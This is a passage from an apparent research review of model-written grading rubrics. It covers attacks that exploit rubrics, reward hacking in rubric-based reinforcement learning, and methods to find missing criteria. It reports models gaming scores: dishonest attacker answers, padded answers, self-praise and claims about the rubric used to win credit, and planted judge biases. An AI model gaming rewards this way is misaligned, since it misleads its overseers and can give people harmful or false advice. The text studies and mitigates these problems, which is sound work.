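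Each test of a rubric has four steps:

1. A generator reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points. Its prompt doesn't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one.
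4. A verifying model, also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with a list of claims that the documents allow and forbid. The generator never sees this list.

The attack succeeds if its answer breaks the rules in the list and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One task requires the probability, to one decimal place and without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The answer must also be fully faithful to the documents, which describe no trials of prevention and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A Sonnet model's rubric awarded 20 points for giving the probability of prevention as 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

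Qin and colleagues compared eleven generators on 150 of the tasks. They also used a harder set of 45 tasks, on which attacks had succeeded against at least two of three earlier generators. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Generator | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 11% | 42% |
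| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |

The first column better shows how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the hard tasks for their difficulty. Even in that column, the rates are for answers designed to exploit the rubric.

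Better rubrics for these tasks are possible. When Qin and colleagues turned the lists of allowed and forbidden claims into rubrics, no attack succeeded on the hard set. The verifying model used the same lists, though, so this shows only that the criteria can work if somebody already knows where the trap is. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks. Seven of the eleven generators did no better, perhaps because the attacker could learn from their specific criteria what to claim.

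Attacks succeeded far more often with some kinds of obstacle than with others. For three Claude generators, they succeeded in 52% to 60% of the tasks with too little evidence and in 16% to 24% of those with conflicting sources. None succeeded when the question had a false premise, so the models can evidently write criteria that deal with some impossible requests.

### Telling the generator what to check

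If generators leave out honesty criteria only because nobody asks for them, asking should fix the problem. Qin and colleagues added an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, but they didn't mention in it that the tasks were impossible.

| Generator | Usual prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 42% | 36% |
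| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

All three generators did better on the hard tasks, but attacks still succeeded on 22% to 49% of them. Only Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant, and it would not be after correcting for the three comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether the new rubrics gave too much credit for refusing answerable questions.

These results limit the argument that naming a requirement is easier than meeting it. A generator can easily write "doesn't go beyond the evidence", but to stop the attack on the ivermectin question, it also has to avoid inferring a probability of zero from the absence of trials. The Sonnet rubric had a criterion based on that false inference, and adding another about faithfulness to the evidence wouldn't remove the points for 0.0%. Successful attacks can therefore come from wrong criteria as well as missing ones, and the published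 rates don't separate the two.

The rates also depend heavily on the verifying model. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics by Opus 5, kept the attacks and the judge's scores the same, and changed only the model that decided whether an answer had broken the rules. Attacks succeeded in 33% of tasks with Opus 5 as the verifying model, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-Sol. The other two models flagged all 15 attacks that Opus flagged, and many more.

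Nobody has checked those extra verdicts by hand, so it isn't clear which model is most accurate. In an earlier check of different answers, one of the researchers agreed with Opus on 38 of 40. The comparison also covers only Opus 5's rubrics, so another verifying model might change the ranking of the generators. This matters for Opus 5 in particular, because it came first in a test where it was also the attacker and the verifying model.

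### When the attacker and the generator are the same model

Qin and colleagues repeated the attacks on Opus 5's rubrics with a different attacker, GPT-5.5. Together with the main results, this gives three of the four figures needed for a comparison like the one between models A and B:

| Rubrics by | Attacks by Opus 5 | Attacks by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 of 45 | not reported |

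Opus 5 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 against Opus 5's own rubrics. On the set of 150 tasks, the figures were 12 and 10. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the hard set runs from a 13-percentage-point advantage for Opus 5 to a 9-point advantage for GPT-5.5.

The table lacks only a test of GPT-5.5 attacking its own rubrics. If it makes no difference whether the attacker wrote the rubric, GPT-5.5 should succeed in about 29 of 45 tasks, which is 30 minus the one-task difference between the attackers. A much higher number would suggest that models are better at exploiting rubrics they wrote themselves.

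Even the full table would provide little evidence on whether models leave out the failures they are prone to, because an attacker reads the rubric and looks for weaknesses on purpose, while the hypothesis concerns mistakes a model makes when trying to answer well. An attacker from another company could find a gap in the rubric that exactly matches a mistake the generator itself tends to make.

Qin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with ordinary answers. An Opus model wrote rubrics for 18 hard tasks, and a Sonnet model answered each task five times without seeing the rubric. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest. In the other 13, an honest answer always scored highest, so the rubrics that attackers could exploit were still good enough to pick out an honest answer from an ordinary set.

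This is mildly reassuring, but 13 tasks is a small sample. If the true failure rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The generator and the answerer were also different models, although from the same company. Having an Opus model answer the same questions would have tested the hypothesis better.

### The same tasks defeat different generators

In ImpossibleRubrics, different generators mostly fail on the same tasks, which would be unlikely if each model had its own blind spots. Sonnet 5's and DeepSeek's rubrics failed on all 16 of the hard tasks where Opus 5's failed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek had the same outcome on 32 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with about 25 expected if their failures were unrelated. Qin and colleagues conclude that the difficulty depends largely on the task and not on the generator.

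The same generator also doesn't always fail on the same task. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, 27 of the 45 tasks had at least one rubric that the attacker beat and at least one that it didn't. A model that was unable to identify a problem would fail every time. Some of this variation comes from the attack and the grading, since repeating those steps with the same rubrics changed the outcome in 3 of 22 tasks, but that is probably too little to explain all of it. Many of Opus 4.8's bad rubrics seem to come more from chance than from a consistent inability to identify the problem.

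The overlap and the variation both count against the hypothesis that each model reliably omits checks for its own characteristic failures. They are compatible with a weaker hypothesis, that models share a tendency to answer when they shouldn't and often omit checks for it.

### Whether other models can use the same rubric

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) is sometimes taken as evidence that each model judges quality by its own standard. In the study's method, called GER-Eval, five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text and then used those criteria to score texts. Each set of criteria applies to a whole type of task, such as summarising biomedical papers, not to a single prompt.

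When a model used its own criteria, the scores it gave with scored examples mostly agreed with those it gave without them. Siro and colleagues conclude that each model evaluates consistently but differently from the others, and that each has its own "evaluation dialect".

The second half of that conclusion depends on the type of text. Siro and colleagues had several models apply criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama's criteria, the correlations between models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 for dialogue, but from −0.19 to 0.39 for biomedical summaries. Like Llama's, GPT-4o's dialogue criteria carried over reasonably well between models, apart from a few such as humour and politeness.

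Chen, Han and colleagues cite this study in their survey as a reason not to generate a rubric once and use it with every model. That seems too strong, given the dialogue results. The biomedical results may also have a different explanation, which is that the models were bad at judging biomedical summaries, whoever wrote the criteria. Even when they used criteria written by people, their scores had a correlation of at most 0.30 with human scores.

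The study also provides little evidence about omissions, because how closely two models' scores agree doesn't show whether a rubric lacks an important criterion. Siro and colleagues did compare the generated criteria with people's, but they counted how many generated criteria had a human counterpart, not how many human criteria the models had left out. Their results suggest that models differ most on tasks that need specialist knowledge, where models also seem most likely to leave out their own failures. But Siro and colleagues didn't have the models write any of the texts, so they couldn't check whether a model's criteria missed its own mistakes.

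### Models that make the same mistakes

Work on correlated errors helps to explain why an omission in one model's rubrics might appear in another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

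| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two strangers would exceed it. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. After allowing for factors such as accuracy, pairs of models from the same company on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often.

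More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), found the same trend with a different measure. If the trend has continued, today's leading models may share more of their remaining weaknesses than the models in these studies did.

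None of this research looked at rubrics. A model can answer a medical question wrongly and still write a sensible criterion about it, so correlated errors in answering don't prove that omissions are correlated. But when a model omits a criterion because it doesn't know a fact, another model that doesn't know the fact will probably omit it as well. Shared omissions would make it harder to detect, with the direct test, whether a model leaves out its own failures, and a developer would gain less from having another company's model write the rubric.

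Shared errors can also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used some of the models as judges and compared their verdicts with the correct answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A model that listed the defects for the direct test would likewise leave out the mistakes it shares with the answerer, so human experts need to do that step.

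## What happens when models are trained against generated criteria

Developers also use scores from generated rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the model being trained, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The policy's score can rise without the policy getting better at what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

### From a rubric score to a reward

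*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set out the method that much later work builds on. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions, both using reference answers. The average rubric had 7.5 criteria, and the model labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. When the researchers used a weighted sum, the labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the error it describes.

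Each training step works like this:

1. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to a question.
2. GPT-4o mini grades each answer with the rubric, which gives a reward $R_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

4. Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

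The best version beat training on a plain 1-to-10 score from the judge by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, and later studies found that policies learn to exploit its mistakes. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy because those questions have an answer key.

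In a second experiment, on HealthBench questions, training with model-written rubrics worked as well as training with physicians' rubrics when the model wrote them from reference answers. The trained policy scored 35.9% with these rubrics, 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics, and 32.0% with rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write weak pitfall criteria because writing good ones requires anticipating how the policy will fail. In one of their rubrics, for a question about a sodium bicarbonate dose, the only pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting the patient's acidity too fast. A policy can avoid it by adding a sentence, so even this criterion rewards extra content.

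The study also has some indirect evidence on whether models write rubrics that leave out the failures they are prone to. Without reference answers, rubrics from a Qwen model the same size as the policy led to a score of 31.9%, while those from five other models led to scores from 31.1% to 34.2%. If the Qwen model's rubrics had large gaps where the policy was weak, they would probably have led to a noticeably lower score than the others.

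### Why training exposes omissions

The finance study showed that an incomplete rubric can still rank existing answers fairly well, but nobody wrote those answers to suit the rubric. During training, the policy makes thousands of attempts, and the updates reinforce whatever scores well. Unlike the attacker in ImpossibleRubrics, the policy can't read the rubric, but it gets far more tries.

Suppose the policy's four answers to the mould question score 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. Their values of $A_i$ are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the highest-scoring answer includes advice to mix bleach with ammonia, training makes that advice more likely along with the rest of the answer.

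During training, a fault can become more common only if the policy sometimes produces it. A fault that no criterion covers earns no points by itself, so it becomes more common mainly when it tends to occur with something that does. For example, longer answers meet more criteria, but they also have more room for false statements.

### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

A policy can also raise its score by exploiting a judge that misapplies good criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed a study to separate the effects of judge errors from those of an incomplete rubric (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

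*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of about 110,000 tasks with rubrics written by models. Several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted criteria with access to a reference answer. A model then merged the drafts, compared two high-scoring answers and added harder criteria. The merging was meant to make up for any one model's blind spots. Training on this data looked very successful by rubric score. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters reached 69.3 on HealthBench, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5.

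Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then made two checks:

- **Judge error:** the panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between its verdicts and the training judge's came from the judging.
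- **Incomplete rubrics:** the panel compared the trained model with the original, both with the rubric and without it.

To measure judge error, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since a checkpoint 25 steps earlier. They then calculated what share of the weight of these criteria came from ones that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a compound requirement, only implied what the criterion asked for, or included something merely related to it.

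*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a more blatant case. By the end of one training run, simple text matching flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for describing how correct or complete they were, or for referring to the rubric. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such claims alone, the policy's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

A better judge can prevent much of this, but it can't add a missing criterion. For the second check, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model trained with the stronger judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

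| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, and the rubrics help to explain why. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Many presence criteria require a specific correct fact, but an answer can include that fact alongside false claims.

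The lower correctness rating may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable statements, because the scale counts false claims. When the model met more presence criteria, it made more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed. The extra errors could still harm a patient who acts on one of them.

The main weaknesses of this evidence are that every judge was a model and that the instructions for judging without the rubric weren't neutral. Under those instructions, judges had to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. I think most patients would accept that standard, but it penalizes errors in a way the training rubrics mostly didn't.

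The same trained model showed a weaker version of this pattern on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points and conciseness by 1.38. Presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, so expert rubrics can also favour longer answers. The researchers used HealthBench only for testing, so these results don't show what training on the physicians' rubrics would do.

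Comparing the training runs gives a rough estimate of how much the weak judge and the incomplete rubrics each lowered quality. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the stronger judge therefore avoided more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science. The remaining decline probably overstates the effect of incomplete rubrics, since the stronger judge also made mistakes. The estimates also rest on only one training run per setting.

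Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping. The policy writes answers after seeing the rubric, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing it. Under the weak judge, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But answers written to a rubric miss what the rubric misses, so the measure can't show that the rubric has left something out.

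*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding by changing the reward to a weighted harmonic mean of the rubric score and precision, the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and correct. With equal weights, an answer with a rubric score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 would get 0.64. This penalises padding without a separate criterion for each kind, but it relies on the judge to identify correctly which statements are true.

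### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

Training can also reduce a quality that the rubric does check. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into dimensions and found that scores on some dimensions fell as the total score rose. A weighted sum allows this because gains on one criterion can offset losses on another.

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a six-week-old baby, who needs urgent medical care. The rubric has one critical criterion with a weight of 5 and twenty minor ones with a weight of 1:

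| Criteria | Total weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs urgent care | 5 | met | not met |
| Three others about getting care | 3 | 3 met | 2 met |
| Eight about comfort at home | 8 | 3 met | 7 met |
| Nine about causes and background | 9 | 2 met | 6 met |
| **Score from a weighted sum** | **25** | **0.52** | **0.60** |

Answer B wins even though it leaves out the most important advice. This way of winning will often be easier for a policy to learn, because giving general tips requires less medical judgement than recognising an emergency.

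*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much such additions raise the reward. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and graded them again with RubricHub-style rewards. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

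Their remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision. A group earns its weight only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict on it. The description ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

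If the first two rows of the fever table form one group and the other rows form two more, answer A scores 8/25, or 0.32, and answer B scores 0. The protection is limited, because if B met all the criteria in the other two groups, it would score 17/25, or 0.68, and still wouldn't send the baby to a doctor.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each example, while appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or hard to find in the text.

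| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

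Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points with the weighted sum. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, so the sum caused some of the drop. Shorter answers recovered almost none of the lost points.

But ProRubric still left the model well below where it started. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another. I doubt this is the main reason, because the single-group version can't have that problem and did no better. Missing criteria could explain part of the remaining loss. The single-group version also gave the policy less to learn from, since answers to the same prompt often got identical rewards.

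In medicine, grouping wasn't clearly better than asking the judge for one overall score. But in science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler changes to the scoring recovered at most 3.2.

Another result suggests that the same rubrics can be safe when a developer optimizes against them less strongly. Fine-tuning the model on RubricHub's answers, each the highest-scoring of six on its rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Choosing among six answers is much weaker optimization than reinforcement learning. But those answers came from other models, which may simply have been better at medicine.

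The damage also depended on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers in writing, but they disagreed in science. When they had a clear preference there, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-Luna chose it 90.3% of the time. One model's judgment without a rubric is therefore weak evidence that training did harm.

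### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares rubric exploitation to overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to one fixed rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by scoring answers on a different random part of the rubric at each step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same part, so their rewards remain comparable.

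Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is independently dropped with a 50% chance, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from an advantage that rests on one criterion.

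Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy on two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table shows Claude's scores in per cent, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
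|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the trained model's HealthBench-Hard score peaked around step 240 and then fell when Claude was the judge, but kept rising, to 72%, when GPT-4o mini was. Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. A developer who can afford regular checks by a strong judge would do better to stop training near the peak.

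Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of dropout to disrupting shortcuts, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation. Dropout can't correct an omission, because a subset of a rubric can't include a criterion that the full rubric lacks. Correcting an omission requires changing the criteria, either before training, as in *RubricArmor*, or during it, as in *MetaRubric* (2026).

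### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell when reward hacking began or which weakness the policy exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made both visible by planting the weakness themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is the usual rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and self-praise.

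Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, they think the feature appeared too rarely in the model's answers for the model to discover the bonus. Hacking could leave the model worse than before training. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

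Hacking generally began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On the instruction-following data, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began around step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and hacking began around step 478. Faults that a rubric doesn't check might also spread fastest when they already accompany good answers, but CHERRL didn't test this.

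Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking begins. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The better version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were within the expected range or at most six steps outside it. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three of the six runs.

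The agent doesn't correct the reward, and the study covers only biases in the judge. CHERRL's ordinary and biased scores depend on the same rubric, so the gap between them can't reveal a missing criterion. The agent might notice a fault the rubric doesn't check because it reads the answers, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on faults that earned a bonus.

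## Methods for finding missing criteria

A generator can omit a criterion even when it has the relevant knowledge, or because it lacks a fact the criterion depends on. Further passes by the same model can correct the first kind of omission, but correcting the second usually requires outside information, such as other models' answers, documents or input from people. The methods below differ mainly in how much outside information they use.

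### Attacking the rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have a model look for omissions by trying to cheat the rubric before anyone trains on it. Their method, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric written from the task alone and repeats these steps:

1. An attacker reads the task and the criteria and writes a complete answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. It also describes the answer's defect.
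2. A judge grades the answer one criterion at a time. If the answer fails any, the attacker can use the verdicts to revise it.
3. If the answer passes them all, a quality judge decides whether the defect is really there and does serious harm. It sees the task, the answer and the attacker's description, but not the criteria or the score.
4. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
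5. The judge grades the same answer again. The change stands only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the change is justified and keeps the other valid criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted change.

Suppose the attacker writes an answer that meets all four criteria in the mould rubric but also recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The quality judge confirms the danger, and the repairer adds a criterion against the mixture. RubricArmor weights all criteria equally, so the dangerous answer scores 4/5, or 0.8, while a safe answer that doesn't mention professionals and runs over 200 words scores 0.6. The acceptance test checks only that the score falls, not by how much, so a developer would still have to give the new criterion a suitable weight.

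Yang and colleagues measured average preference accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs, counting a tie as half right. They also tested two reduced versions of the method.

| Version | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric from the task alone | 70.11% |
| The attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| The attacker writes an answer that passes, with no deliberate defect | 72.80% |
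| Full method | 77.09% |

The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 73.97%. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric (second row) helped little. On one set of difficult chat questions it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, perhaps because the repaired rubrics penalised faults that weren't real. Neither reduced version used the quality judge, so the table doesn't show how much of the full method's advantage comes from the deliberate defects and how much from confirming them.

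Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the first rubric and also served as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, while GPT-4.1 mini did the grading. The seven-point gain therefore required almost no outside knowledge, which suggests that many of the original faults were oversights.

The extra rounds may also have given Flash-Lite, which ran at low reasoning effort, more time to work out the right answers. Three of the four largest gains, each of 12 or 13 points, were on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. A good criterion for these questions often has to contain the solution. GLM-5.1's first rubrics already reached 85.4% on JudgeBench, and it gained less than one point there. A single call to Flash-Lite at high reasoning effort would be a useful control.

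A rubric that survives the attacks can still have serious omissions. If a model hasn't learned that bleach reacts with ammonia, it won't generate an attack that mixes the two, and the same model acting as quality judge wouldn't flag an answer that mixed them by accident. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can also end up in the revised rubric.

The repaired rubrics helped in training. Across three small policies trained on 2,000 real user prompts, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On HealthBench-Hard, the policies trained with its rubrics had the highest average scores, but led the next-best method by only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

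### Adding and pruning

Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, combines similar probes with evidence from sample answers. For each task, it starts with five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. It then works in three stages.

**Generate.** GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics. A judge applies each criterion $c$ to the sample answers, which gives the criterion's "edge":

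$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge.

**Add.** Four steps then look for missing criteria:

- Gap fill takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- Prompt coverage splits the task into separate requirements and adds a criterion for any that the rubric doesn't fully check.
- Negative probing has the model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer that sees only the task and one answer lists the defects, and another call turns the uncovered ones into criteria.
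- Completeness probing has the model write an answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

Rubricon deletes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10 or if a model judges that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy it.

The table shows the average rank correlation with expert rubrics on four benchmarks after each step of the first round.

| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Rank correlation |
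|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selecting the best draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

A second round raised the correlation to 0.428. In the first round, the two probing steps accounted for about two thirds of the improvement, while rereading the prompt for uncovered requirements added nothing on average. A model apparently finds more omissions when it has a specific bad answer to examine, as in RubricArmor's ablation. The benefit of pruning is less certain. Most of its average gain came from ProfBench, which has few tasks, and it lowered the correlation on ACE from 0.376 to 0.354.

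Tkachenko and colleagues also merged all five drafts without removing duplicates. This gave 0.402, almost as much as a full round of refinement, but with 103 criteria per rubric. Oddly, merging helped but gap fill, which draws on the same drafts, did not. A point made in all five drafts counts five times in the merged rubric, so merging may have helped by giving more weight to whatever the model writes consistently. In that case, the gain would come from better weights and not from finding omissions.

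GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, the strong sample answers and the probes. The outside information was Llama's answers, verdicts from a separate judge (GPT-5 mini) and, on two benchmarks, material from experts. The first drafts already had the expert material, so that material alone can't explain the later gains.

Pruning can also create omissions. Like the filter in recursive rubric decomposition, it may delete a criterion that penalizes a fault the strong model has and the weak model doesn't. This would be an own-failure omission even though the generator had produced the right criterion.

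Another risk is that pruning removes useful criteria. In a HealthBench example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. The added criteria lowered the correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.613 to 0.420, and pruning then raised it to 0.925. Pruning sensibly removed a criterion that penalised an answer for stating plainly that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. But it also removed a criterion against advice that could make things worse, such as encouraging the friend to walk or run.

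Tkachenko and colleagues defend such deletions by arguing that future answers are unlikely to have these faults and that no rubric can list every conceivable fault. That is reasonable for comparing leading models, but a small model in training might well give the bad advice. Still, Rubricon's rubrics did no obvious damage in their training test. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 0.739 on unseen HealthBench questions, compared with 0.708 for one trained on rubrics from recursive decomposition.

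### Learning from the policy's answers

Probing depends on a model imagining what might go wrong. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead look for missing criteria in the answers that a policy writes during training. Each time a prompt comes up, they do the following:

1. They pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
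2. Another model, o3-mini, lists the differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Its instructions forbid criteria that come only from its own knowledge and don't relate to either answer.
3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers with these criteria as well as the original ones.

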